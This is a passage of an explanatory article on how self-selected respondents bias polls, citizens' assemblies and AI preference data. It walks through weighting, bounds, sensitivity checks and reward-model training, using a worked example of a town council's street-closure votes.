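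Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve any conflicts between the principles. The final list includes being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm to anyone. Those aims can conflict, but one person can sincerely hold both, so finding them on the same list isn't evidence of selection.

### Who is answering in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have mostly recruited paid participants. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked possible answers to 5 to 20 questions. OpenAI chose the questions, so participants couldn't ask only about their own interests. It compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and found about 80 per cent agreement. Participants had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges introduced selection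 bias.

A data-labelling company recruited participants for the five-country dataset with the partial core and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. *AI and Collective Decisions* recruited a politically balanced sample through Prolific for $10 an hour. Its participants needed a desktop computer, at least a year's work experience and a free hour, and had to agree to share audio with strangers and return a week later. Shy people with unpredictable work schedules would probably not have taken part, whatever their politics.

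Like the web-panel members in the experiment on guns and crime, these paid participants may not care what a study is about. A researcher can also assign them questions at random and pay them to come back. But the results describe people who do online tasks for pay.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests whether software can do part of the work. In one version, an AI agent interviews each participant and then represents that person in a discussion with agents playing members of the public, governments and companies. The agent could give the participant's likely view on topics the participant would have skipped, but it might guess wrong, and people who decline the interview have no agent.

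### Open consultations and random assemblies

At the other extreme, anyone may join an open consultation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that vTaiwan, which has used Polis to discuss laws on technology, has attracted more than 200,000 participants since 2014 and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. In December 2024, vTaiwan held a consultation on regulating AI. An open process can reach people with relevant experience whom no survey company would find, but the convener can't tell how participants' opinions compare with those of the country's population.

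Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to avoid this problem by posting many random invitations, then choosing members from those who volunteer (*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). But people still select themselves when they decide whether to volunteer. In Winterthur, Switzerland, 37 of 300 people accepted an invitation to help distribute arts funding. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that for most assemblies, only 2 to 5 per cent of those invited accept.

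Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, shows how strongly the topic can affect who volunteers. Its invitations reached an estimated 60,000 people, and 1,715 volunteered for 110 places. Only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, although their share of the population corresponded to 6.5 places. These figures imply that about 0.1 per cent of the unconcerned people invited volunteered, compared with about 3 per cent of everyone else invited. That is a ratio of roughly 27 to one, and a ratio of three to one was enough to reverse the result of the council's poll.

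Flanigan and colleagues propose choosing members from the volunteers with a probability inversely proportional to their chance of volunteering. If 1 per cent of one kind of person volunteers and 4 per cent of another, each volunteer of the first kind should be four times as likely to get a place. The method needs good estimates of those chances and enough volunteers of each kind. The researchers left concern about climate out of their main analysis because the method couldn't have filled 6.5 places from four people.

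If every assembly member votes on every question, differences in who answered can't make the assembly's votes inconsistent, but members' views may still differ from those of people who didn't take part.

### When self-selection is worth keeping

People who choose to respond may have a better claim to be heard than people who need a voucher to respond. A shopkeeper whose income depends on the high street has more at stake than someone who drives down it twice a year. She may also know things others don't, such as when the delivery lorries come. If the council weights everyone equally, a mild preference among many people can override a serious loss for a few. Huang and colleagues had a practical reason too, since people who knew nothing about AI often gave useless answers.

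It is easiest to check whether volunteers know more than other people when the questions have right answers. *Design and evaluation of crowdsourcing platforms based on users' confidence judgments* (Nili Ahmadabadi, Haghifam and colleagues, 2024) notes that platforms that use volunteers to solve problems often rank them by their scores on a preliminary test. The paper's own designs use people's confidence in their answers. No such test can settle whether a street should be closed. People who respond may also be angrier, have more free time, or belong to a group that told them to respond, and none of these is a reason to give their answers more weight.

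A council that wants strong feelings to count can ask every resident to score each plan from 0 to 10. Suppose the 600 A-first residents care only a little and score A, B and C at 6, 5 and 4, while the 400 C-first residents score them at 0, 5 and 10. The averages are 3.6 for A, 5.0 for B and 6.4 for C. C wins because the minority cares more, and everyone can see that from the scores. The result can't be a cycle, because each plan has a single average.

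The council's original polls also gave the C-first residents extra weight, but only on A against C, where they were three times as likely to vote. Both groups had equal weight on the other two questions. The council would have produced the same cycle if it had asked everyone, measured how strongly they felt about each pair, and counted the C-first votes three times on A against C and once on the other two. To avoid the cycle, it has to combine how strongly people feel about all the options instead of setting weights separately for each pair.

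People can sway the result by exaggerating their scores. If the A-first residents gave 10, 5 and 0 instead, A would win with an average of 6.0. Winterthur's arts committee spent half of its budget using the Method of Equal Shares, which makes exaggeration harder. Each member controlled an equal share of the money, which could go only to projects they had voted for. The method considers the most popular projects first and funds a project if its supporters' remaining shares can pay for it. A minority that agrees on a project can therefore fund it without outvoting anyone.

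*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies a similar idea to choosing opinions for a report on a consultation. If 1,000 people take part and the report has room for five opinions, any 200 people who support the same opinion must include at least one who supports an opinion on the list. Under both rules, the organiser decides openly how much influence a minority should have and applies that decision to every item. Neither rule gives any influence to people who didn't take part.

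## Correcting data already collected

An analyst who receives a finished dataset can't send new invitations or follow up on missing answers. In the council's poll on closing the high street all week (A) or leaving it open (C), A got 33 per cent of the 180 votes, although 60 per cent of the town prefers it. How much of that error an analyst can remove depends on what the council recorded about the voters and the residents who didn't vote.

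### Two assumptions behind most corrections

Suppose all 400 C-first residents hold a parking permit, none of the 600 A-first residents does, and the polling software recorded whether each voter had one. The council knows how many permits it has issued, so it can see that permit holders voted at a higher rate than other residents.

To correct for this, the analyst has to assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that, given what the council has recorded, whether an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Some groups can still answer far more often than others. For example, permit holders can vote at three times the rate of other residents, as long as, within each group, those who prefer A are as likely to vote as those who prefer C.

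The analyst also needs positivity, which means that everyone has some chance of answering. If nobody without a permit had voted, the analyst would have no votes to multiply for 600 of the town's 1,000 adults, and would have to report on permit holders alone or guess what the others think.

Analysts can detect a failure of positivity from empty groups, but they may be unable to tell from the data that answers are not missing at random. Suppose permits are only a rough guide to opinion: 300 of the 400 holders prefer C, and so do 100 of the other 600 residents. As before, 10 per cent of the people who prefer A vote and 30 per cent of the people who prefer C, with or without a permit. A gets 10 of the 100 votes from permit holders and 50 of the 80 votes from everyone else. If the analyst gives both groups their correct shares of the town, A's estimated support is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 62.5 = 41.5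 per cent. The correction removes about 8 points of a 27-point error, and the analyst could not detect the remaining error from the votes.

According to *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017), most methods for learning from rankings either ignore how a full ranking became incomplete or assume that which items people ranked is unrelated to the order they would have put them in. A list of someone's three favourite films breaks that assumption, because the person's preferences determine which films are on it.

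### Weighting people by type

In poststratification, the analyst estimates an answer within each group and averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's known share of the population. If permits match opinions exactly, every voter without a permit chose A and every permit holder chose C. A's estimated support is therefore 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 per cent, which is correct.

Inverse propensity weighting gives the same figure. The analyst weights each answer by one over the probability that it was given. Of the 600 residents without a permit, 60 voted (10 per cent), so each of their votes counts 10 times. Of the 400 permit holders, 120 voted (30 per cent), so each of their votes counts about 3.3 times. The weighted votes add up to 600 for A and 400 for C.

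The two methods give the same result here because the analyst used the same groups for both, but they need different data. Poststratification needs only the size of each group in the population, which a census table may supply. Inverse propensity weighting usually needs a record of everyone who could have answered, including those who didn't. A chatbot company has such a record if it logs every response it displays, rated or not. But inverse propensity weighting can use dozens of characteristics at once, because a statistical model can estimate each person's chance of answering from all of them.

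Each question also needs its own weights. In the A–B and B–C polls, 20 per cent of each group voted, so every vote gets a weight of 5. After weighting, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60 per cent, and the cycle is gone. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the weighted votes would rank the plans A, B, C.

An analyst who gave each resident one weight for all three polls would still get the cycle. Over the three polls, residents without a permit cast 0.5 votes per head and permit holders cast 0.7, which gives weights of 2 and 1.43. With these weights, A would beat B with 68 per cent, B would beat C with 68 per cent, and C would still beat A with 59 per cent. Ordinary demographic weighting also gives each person a single weight, so it can balance a whole dataset but leave each question unbalanced.

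### Groups with few people

Using more characteristics makes it more plausible that answers are missing at random within each group, but it also makes the groups smaller. Gelman and colleagues began with more than 6,000 combinations of sex, race, age, education and state for their Xbox survey, which had about 7,500 respondents a day. Adding party, political outlook and past vote, with three answers each, multiplied the number of combinations by 27, to about 176,000. That is more than twice the number of people in the main analysis, so at least half the groups were empty.

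Ordinary poststratification has no estimate for an empty group and a very noisy one for a group of four. Multilevel regression fills the gap by borrowing from similar groups. In a simple version,

estimate for a group = s × the group's own result + (1 − s) × the result predicted from similar groups

where s rises towards 1 as the group gets larger. Suppose similar groups differ from one another by about 12 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, s is then roughly n ÷ (n + 16), where n is the number of respondents in the group. If three out of four young shopkeepers favour closure but the model predicts 40 per cent, s is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 40 = 47 per cent. With 400 young shopkeepers, s would be 0.96 and the prediction would hardly matter.

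This reduces some of the noise by assuming that similar groups have similar opinions. It makes a small group with unusual views look more typical than it is, which is a drawback when the purpose is to find out what minorities think. The analyst still needs the population share of every group. Censuses don't record party affiliation, so Gelman and colleagues took the shares from an exit poll.

### What large weights cost

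Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few people end up speaking for many. If the weights are unrelated to the answers, survey statisticians estimate the loss with

equivalent number of equally weighted answers = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the A–C poll, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 7,333, so the 180 votes give about as much precision as 136 equally weighted votes. The loss of precision is similar in professional polling. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 voters in which weighting and survey design raised the margin of sampling error from 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

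Weighting makes the result much less precise when very few members of one group answer. If only 1 per cent of the residents without a permit had voted, six votes would each have a weight of 100. The poll's 126 votes would then give about as much precision as 16 equally weighted votes, and any one of the six voters could move the result by 10 percentage points by choosing C.

Analysts often cap extreme weights to prevent this. A cap of 20 would raise the poll's worth from 16 votes to 72. But it would also cut A's estimated support from 60 per cent to 23, because the six voters would stand for 120 residents instead of 600. An analyst who caps weights should therefore report the result at several caps.

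### Combining weights with predictions

Inverse propensity weighting fails if the estimated chances of answering are wrong. An analyst could instead predict what each nonrespondent would have said, but that fails if the predictions are wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods and works if either the estimated chances or the predictions are right.

The analyst starts with a predicted answer for everyone, counted as 1 for A and 0 for C. For each person who did answer, the analyst then adds

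(actual answer − predicted answer) ÷ chance of answering

and averages the total over the whole population. Suppose the prediction for the council's poll is useless, giving every resident a 50 per cent chance of preferring A. The predictions add up to 500. The 60 people who voted for A each add 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, or 300 in all. The 120 who voted for C each subtract 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67, or 200 in all. The total is 600 out of 1,000, which is correct.

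| Estimated support for A | Correct chances of answering (10% and 30%) | Wrong chances of answering (18% for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60% | 60% |
| Useless predictions (50% for everyone) | 60% | 33% |

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rankings of language models. Its method doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. It can estimate Bradley–Terry scores, a Borda count (a language model's average share of wins against the others), and a score based on how long someone would spend with each language model if they kept switching to ones they preferred.

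For each question and pair of models, one machine-learning program predicts the verdict and, where necessary, another predicts the chance that the data contain a verdict. The researchers train these programs on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that the predictions can't be memorised answers. The correction is larger for pairs that people rarely judged and for pairs that strongly affect the final score. An AI judge's opinion can be an extra input, and if the judge is poor, training should give its opinion little weight.

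The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. With 1,000 observations, the 95 per cent intervals for the Borda count contained the true value 94 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 per cent without the correction. For Bradley–Terry scores, the corrected intervals contained the true value 85 to 90 per cent of the time, slightly less often than they should.

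On 32,980 real questions from Arena, the corrected ranking of 20 models largely agreed with the site's earlier one. This is weak evidence for or against the correction, because nobody knows the true ranking and the data described only the questions. Correcting for who voted would require data on the voters' characteristics and a record of visitors who left without voting. Frauen and colleagues warn that their estimates can become unstable when some groups of annotators are very unlikely to answer, and that their method can't remove bias if answers aren't missing at random.

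Switching to a different kind of score doesn't remove selection either. In the council's uncorrected polls, C has the highest Borda count, with an average of 53 per cent, and A has the lowest, with 47. After weighting, A has 60 per cent and C has 40.

### Selection of items and selection of people

A comparison can be missing because a person chose not to make it or because they never came across one of the items. Someone who has never heard of a wine can't prefer it to another. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) corrects for differences in how visible items are.

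They assume that a comparison is observable only if the customer considers both items, and that

chance of observing a pair = chance of considering the first item × chance of considering the second

If customers consider a famous wine 80 per cent of the time and an obscure one 10 per cent of the time, the chance of observing that pair is 8 per cent, and each comparison of the two gets a weight of 12.5. A comparison of two famous wines gets a weight of 1.6. This weighting gives the obscure wine more influence on the fitted preferences than it would have from its few appearances alone.

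These chances depend on the items and are the same for every customer, so all comparisons of a given pair have the same weight and the share preferring each item doesn't change. In the council's A–C poll, this method would weight votes for A and C equally and leave A at 33 per cent. It could make the A–C poll count for more or less than the other two when fitting a single ranking, but it couldn't correct any of the three results.

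The researchers applied their model to 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese wine retailer. It recommended wines better than a method based on popularity, especially kinds of wine that customers hadn't bought before. That comparison tests the whole model, which also learns from customers with similar tastes, so it doesn't show how much the weighting helped. In the data, a customer who bought one kind of wine and not another also counts as preferring the first, even if the second never appeared on their screen.

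Horvitz and Thompson introduced this weighting in survey sampling in 1952. In 2016 and 2017, Schnabel, Joachims and their colleagues brought it to recommender systems and search engines, where people click on or rate mainly what a site shows them. It suits recommender systems well because a site can log what it displayed and can show some items at random. By 2026, researchers were using the same weights for rankings inferred from purchases and, in doubly robust form, for comparisons of language models. Display logs can't record why a person who saw an item chose not to rate it, so correcting for people's own choices still rests on an assumption.

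### Bounds when nobody recorded the types

Suppose the council has only the totals and the number of residents. Three totals are too little data to infer types of rater from the answers themselves, as some reward models do. The analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest support that A could have.

Of the 1,000 residents, 18 per cent voted, and a third of the voters chose A. The share of the town that prefers A is therefore between 6 per cent, if all the nonvoters prefer C, and 6 + 82 = 88 per cent, if they all prefer A. The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't answer. If C won two thirds of the votes, the council would need more than 75 per cent of the town to vote to prove that most residents prefer C.

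The range is wide because bounds assume nothing about the people who are missing. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) points out that, to yield a single figure, weighting and doubly robust estimation need a correct model of who answers or of what they would answer.

Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to publish this uncertainty. They propose a total margin of error, which covers both chance and nonresponse. With no knowledge of the nonrespondents, the best estimate is the midpoint of the range, and

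total margin of error = ½ × √(response rate² ÷ number of respondents + nonresponse rate²)

The New York Times/Siena poll, from the summer of 2024, called more than 113,000 voters to get its 1,532 responses, a response rate of about 1.4 per cent. Donald Trump had 54.4 per cent of the support for the two main candidates, with the usual margin of 2.5 points. The midpoint estimate is 50.1 per cent, with a total margin of 49.3 points. (The equivalent figure for chance alone is 1.3 points, because the total margin describes a typical error in the worst case and not a 95 per cent interval.)

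A pollster can narrow the range by ruling out implausible extremes, such as all nonrespondents supporting the same candidate. About two thirds of US voters identify with a party and split almost evenly between the two, which suggests that Trump's support among nonrespondents was between 30 and 70 per cent. Under that assumption, the total margin falls to 19.7 points. If his support among nonrespondents was instead between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5 per cent with a margin of 5.1 points. His lead disappears under this fairly mild assumption.

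Knowing the respondents' age or sex doesn't narrow the range by itself, because the nonrespondents in each group could still hold any view. Dominitz and Manski therefore call weighting useless for a pollster who knows nothing about nonrespondents. It becomes useful when the pollster can defend a limit on how far respondents and nonrespondents differ within each group.

### How strong would selection have to be?

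A sensitivity check asks how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. In the A–C poll, C got two votes for every vote for A. If people who prefer C are k times as likely to answer, then

A's true share = k ÷ (k + 2)

| How many times as likely C's supporters are to answer | A's true share |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 33% |
| 1.35 | 40% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 83% |
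| 27 | 93% |

A regains its majority if people who prefer C are more than twice as likely to answer. The analyst can compare this threshold with ratios from other settings. In the telephone experiments on topic interest, if a tenth of uninterested people took part, interested people would be 1.35 times as likely to do so, which isn't enough to change the winner. But unhappy chatbot users may be 9.5 times as likely to give feedback as happy ones, and people concerned about the climate were about 27 times as likely to volunteer for Climate Assembly UK. The ratio for a local quarrel over parking could fall anywhere in this range, so the council should not announce a winner from the votes alone.

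Applying the same check to all three polls shows that correcting any one of them could remove the cycle. If C's supporters were more than twice as likely as A's to answer the A–C poll, the town's ranking would be A, B, C. If B's opponents were more than 1.5 times as likely as B's supporters to answer the A–B poll, the ranking would be B, C, A. If B's supporters were more than 1.5 times as likely as C's to answer the B–C poll, it would be C, A, B. An analyst who knows that the cycle is false therefore still can't tell which poll caused it, and choosing the smallest correction that removes the cycle would give the wrong ranking here.

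With more complicated data, an analyst can fit several models of why answers are missing and see whether the conclusion changes. *Sequential identification of nonignorable missing data mechanisms* (2017) does this for a Slovenian opinion survey that asked about independence from Yugoslavia, secession and whether people would vote in the plebiscite. People could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the paper treats "don't know" as a missing answer. It compares several assumptions about who says "don't know", including that saying it is unrelated to what the person would otherwise have answered.

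### Narrowing the range with conversation records

A company often has records of what happened to customers who didn't rate its service. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, have a language model read customer-service conversations and judge, for example, whether the agent solved the problem. They allow the judgements to be inaccurate, but assume that among customers with the same true opinion and the same recorded characteristics, a favourable judgement is equally likely whether or not the customer left a rating.

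Suppose the AI model marks as good 90 per cent of conversations with satisfied raters, 20 per cent of those with dissatisfied raters, and 76 per cent of those with customers who left no rating. If s is the share of customers without ratings who were satisfied, then 0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.76, so s is 80 per cent. The model's mistakes don't bias the answer, because the company can measure them on the customers who left ratings.

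The method gives a range because many mixtures of opinions fit the figures when there are five possible star ratings but only two possible AI judgements. In partly simulated tests based on real customer-service conversations, the ranges were about 89 per cent narrower than bounds calculated without the AI judgements, and their midpoints had about 41 per cent less error than estimates from older methods for answers that are not missing at random.

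The assumption fails if the AI model responds to something that also affects whether people leave ratings. For example, if it mistakes politeness for satisfaction, and polite customers are more likely to fill in the form, its error rates among raters won't apply to everyone else. The researchers advise asking it about the quality of the service, not the customer's personality or history. They also show how to widen the range to allow for a chosen degree of failure in the assumption, though the data can't establish what degree to choose.

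### Selection models

Other methods model how opinions affect the decision to answer, so they can produce a single estimate without assuming that answers are missing at random. The best known is the Heckman selection model from the 1970s. In a version for the council's poll, each resident has a willingness to vote and a leaning towards A or C, both partly explained by recorded characteristics. The unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), with a single correlation between them.

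The analyst can estimate that correlation most reliably by using something that affects voting but not opinion, such as a reminder sent to a random half of the town. If the reminder brings in extra voters who favour A more than the other voters do, the model extends the trend, and its estimate of support for A is higher still among residents who ignored the reminder. This can go wrong, as it did in the Norwegian survey on work during lockdown, where larger rewards brought in different kinds of people than reminders did, and a single correlation can't describe both groups.

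In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst describes respondents and nonrespondents separately and specifies how they differ, for instance by assuming that support for A is 10 points higher among nonrespondents. This makes the assumption easier to see and debate, but the analyst can't estimate the 10-point difference from the collected answers.

Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, combined the Bradley–Terry model for people's choices with a separate model for which comparisons are missing. In a survey about five qualities of teachers, they found little evidence that missing comparisons depended on what the answers would have been. Such a selection model can detect a pattern in the comparisons that respondents skipped, but not selection in who took the survey. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, notes that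 studying why comparisons are missing may also help explain the psychological process involved.

### Balancing extreme ratings

A website that displays star ratings may not know who the raters are or how many people chose not to rate. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) proposes a correction that needs only the ratings and a limit on how much response rates can vary with a person's opinion. The limit, q, is one third if the least willing raters answer at least a third as often as the most willing.

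The method, called the Polarizing-Averaging Aggregator, finds the lowest and highest true averages consistent with the ratings and this limit, and reports the midpoint. In the A–C poll, A's true share could be as low as 14 per cent, if A's supporters were three times as likely to vote, or as high as 60 per cent, if C's supporters were. The midpoint, 37 per cent, is closer to the truth than the original 33 per cent but still gives the wrong winner, because the method cannot determine whose supporters were more likely to vote.

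Guo, Kong and Liu prove that with a very large number of raters, no other method has a smaller worst-case error. On a scale with m points, that error is

(m − 1) × (1 − q) ÷ (2 × (1 + q))

For a seven-point scale and a q of 0.3, even the best possible method can be off by as much as 1.6 points. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so the method may not improve on the plain average for a particular set of ratings. The guarantee also assumes that raters act independently and that everyone with the same opinion is equally likely to post it.

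If the site knows how many people didn't rate, it can use the researchers' other method, the Balanced Extremes Aggregator, which fills in the missing ratings with a mixture of the lowest and highest possible scores, in proportions that depend on how many people gave each. The researchers found that it performed close to the best possible in simulations of the worst case.

Guo and colleagues tested both methods on hotel ratings. In a private survey, 96,646 guests rated their stay. Guests could then post a public review, and they posted 47,820. On a seven-point scale, the private ratings averaged 5.53 and the public ones 5.75. The Polarizing-Averaging method gave 5.66, which closed about 40 per cent of the gap. The Balanced Extremes method gave 6.03, which more than doubled the original gap. They suggest that real ratings are spread more smoothly than the extreme cases they designed that method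 for. The private survey was also voluntary, so its average may differ from the true average among all guests.

### Choosing a method

| Data the analyst holds | Method | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's type, and each type's share of the population | Poststratification | Within each type, people who answered and people who didn't hold the same views on average | The result moves a lot when the analyst adds another characteristic |
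| The same, but with small or empty groups | Multilevel regression with poststratification | As above, and similar groups have similar views | Predictions for small groups don't match new answers from them |
| Characteristics of everyone who could have answered | Inverse propensity weighting | Answers are missing at random, and everyone has some chance of answering | A few people have most of the weight |
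| The same, with good predictors of people's answers | Doubly robust estimation | As above, but only one of the two models has to be right | Weighting alone and prediction alone give very different results |
| A log of which items people saw | Weighting by item visibility | Whether a comparison is missing depends on the items and not on the person | Different kinds of people respond at different rates to the same pair |
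| Totals and the response rate | Worst-case bounds | None about the people who didn't answer | The range is too wide to decide anything |
| Totals, and response ratios from similar cases | Sensitivity check | The true ratio lies within the range tried | The winner changes within that range |
| Records of what happened to people who didn't rate | Bounds narrowed by AI judgements | The AI model's error rates are the same for raters and non-raters with the same opinion | No mixture of opinions fits the judgements, even allowing for chance |
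| Something random that changed who answered, such as a reminder | Selection model | Willingness to answer and opinion are related in the way the model specifies | The result changes with the assumed distribution |
| Ratings, and a limit on how much response rates vary | Polarizing-Averaging | The limit is right, and people with the same opinion are equally likely to answer | A random sample of raters and non-raters gives an average outside the method's range |

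## Training a reward model when the respondents are unknown

An AI developer often has no record of who chose between two answers and who declined to, so it can't weight the labels accordingly. Training still produces a score for every answer, and when raters disagree, the scores follow a known voting rule.

### Why a single score gives a Borda ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the rater's instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks items by their Borda count, or average share of wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each item any score.

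The main step is a condition that the best-fitting scores must meet for every item:

sum of the item's predicted shares against the others = sum of its actual shares against the others

At the best fit, each item's predicted sum must equal its actual sum. If the predicted sum were too low, raising the item's score would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. Suppose A has a larger actual sum than B but a score no higher than B's. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third item and wins at most half of its contests with B. This would make A's predicted sum no larger than B's, contradicting their actual sums, so A must have the higher score.

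This argument uses only the share of wins in each pair, so it holds even if different people judged different pairs.

A Borda ranking can cause harm even if everyone responds. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time but may leave a few students unable to afford college.

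A Borda count measures how often an answer wins but not how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using only anonymous comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* similarly argues that the standard approach gives too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

### The council's plans as training data

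Suppose that A, B and C are answers to one prompt and that, as with the council's residents, 60 per cent of raters rank them A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them C, B, A. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry model learns from equal numbers of labels on each pair. Data pass the triangle test if the three shares in the second column add up to between 1 and 2.

| Who responds more | Shares for A over B, B over C, C over A | Cycle? | Triangle sum | Borda counts of A, B, C | Order learned |
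|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60%, 60%, 40% | No | 1.60 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | A, B, C |
| C-first raters, at twice the rate, on A–C only | 60%, 60%, 57% | Yes | 1.77 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | A, B, C |
| C-first raters, at three times the rate, on A–C only | 60%, 60%, 67% | Yes | 1.87 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 | C, B, A |
| A-first raters on A–B and B–C, and C-first raters on A–C, at three times the rate | 82%, 82%, 67% | Yes | 2.30 | 0.58, 0.50, 0.42 | A, B, C |
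| C-first raters, at three times the rate, on every pair | 33%, 33%, 67% | No | 1.33 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | C, B, A |

The only dataset that fails the triangle test still gives the majority's order, because the majority's heavy response on two pairs outweighs the minority's on the third. A developer who screened datasets for cycles would reject it, even though it is harmless, and would train on the dataset in the last row, which contains no cycle but gives the reverse order.

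When selection affects only the A–C pair, the cycle appears once the response ratio passes 1.5, but the learned order doesn't change until the ratio passes 2.25. Between those values, the data look inconsistent, but the model still ranks the answers correctly.

The number of labels on each pair also matters, since pairs with more labels have more influence on the scores. Suppose A–B and B–C have 200 labels each, and C wins 67 per cent of the A–C labels. The model ranks C first if the A–C pair has more than 120 labels, and A first if it has fewer. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking by showing raters the A–C pair less often.

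The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO also learns a Borda ranking, in which each rival answer is weighted by how often it appears in the data.

In one example, two equally large groups rate three answers. One group scores them 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average score. If the first two answers are equally common in the data, DPO ranks the second above the first when the third makes up 2 per cent of the answers, but ranks the first above the second when the third makes up 4 per cent. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

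To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated how strongly different groups of Americans favoured each option in 1,519 Pew survey questions. They kept the respondents and their opinions fixed and varied only how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136. In half of the cases, changing less than 23 per cent of the mix of options was enough. Self-selection by raters would add to the problem.

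### Smoothing and filtering conflicting labels

A developer who treats conflicting labels as mistakes may use label smoothing, a common remedy that trains the model as though each label had a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10 per cent, a 60 per cent share becomes 58 per cent and a 67 per cent share becomes 63 per cent. Smoothing moves every Borda count towards one half by the same proportion, so it makes the model less confident in a false ranking but leaves the order unchanged.

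Filtering out inconsistent votes can make the problem worse. The council collected 580 votes in its three polls, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them ranks the plans C, B, A. Suppose a developer deletes every vote that contradicts this ranking. That removes 300 votes, all from A-first residents, and keeps 280, all from C-first residents. The remaining data are perfectly consistent, and a new model would fit them very well. Testing the model on votes filtered in the same way would not reveal that the A-first residents' votes are missing.

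The developer could instead keep only the majority's votes on each pair. A would then always beat B, B would always beat C, and C would always beat A. Each plan would have a Borda count of one half, and the model would give all three the same score.

Deleting minority labels is reasonable if they are mistakes, but anonymous labels can't show whether they are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which the labels split evenly. Every rater might be choosing at random, in which case the developer should reduce noise. Half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other, in which case the developer should personalise the model. Or nobody might have a preference and the form might have forced them to choose, in which case the developer should ask a better question. All three situations produce the same anonymous data, so no analysis of those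 data can reliably tell a developer which remedy to use.

Two changes to data collection would help. Raters could have the option of choosing neither answer, which would reveal how many have no preference. Some raters could also answer the same question twice, because

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = half the persistent disagreement

Persistent disagreement measures how much people differ in their usual answers, from 0 if everyone has the same tendencies to 1 if half the pool always gives one answer and half always gives the other. In the council's A–C poll, a third of the voters chose A and two thirds chose C, so two voters picked at random would disagree 44 per cent of the time. If each voter would give the same answer again, persistent disagreement is 0.89. If instead every voter chose at random, picking C two times in three, a single voter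 asked twice would also give different answers 44 per cent of the time, and persistent disagreement would be 0.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 512 anonymous labels per question. They added between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated answers, and the same number of labels from raters who could decline to choose. They could reliably identify the right remedy only when they added both.

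Repeated answers would have stopped the developer from deleting 300 of the council's votes as noise, but C would still have had two-thirds of the A–C poll because the residents who stayed away gave no answers.

### Modelling disagreement as a spread of scores

A developer can try to represent disagreement instead of removing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores with a probability for each. One version uses a bell curve with its own mean and spread for every answer, and the categorical version uses a fixed list of possible scores.

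They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The training data didn't record which instruction a rater had followed. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone. The method therefore detected that the combined data lacked some information.

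The spread of scores also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. Using the categorical version and judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

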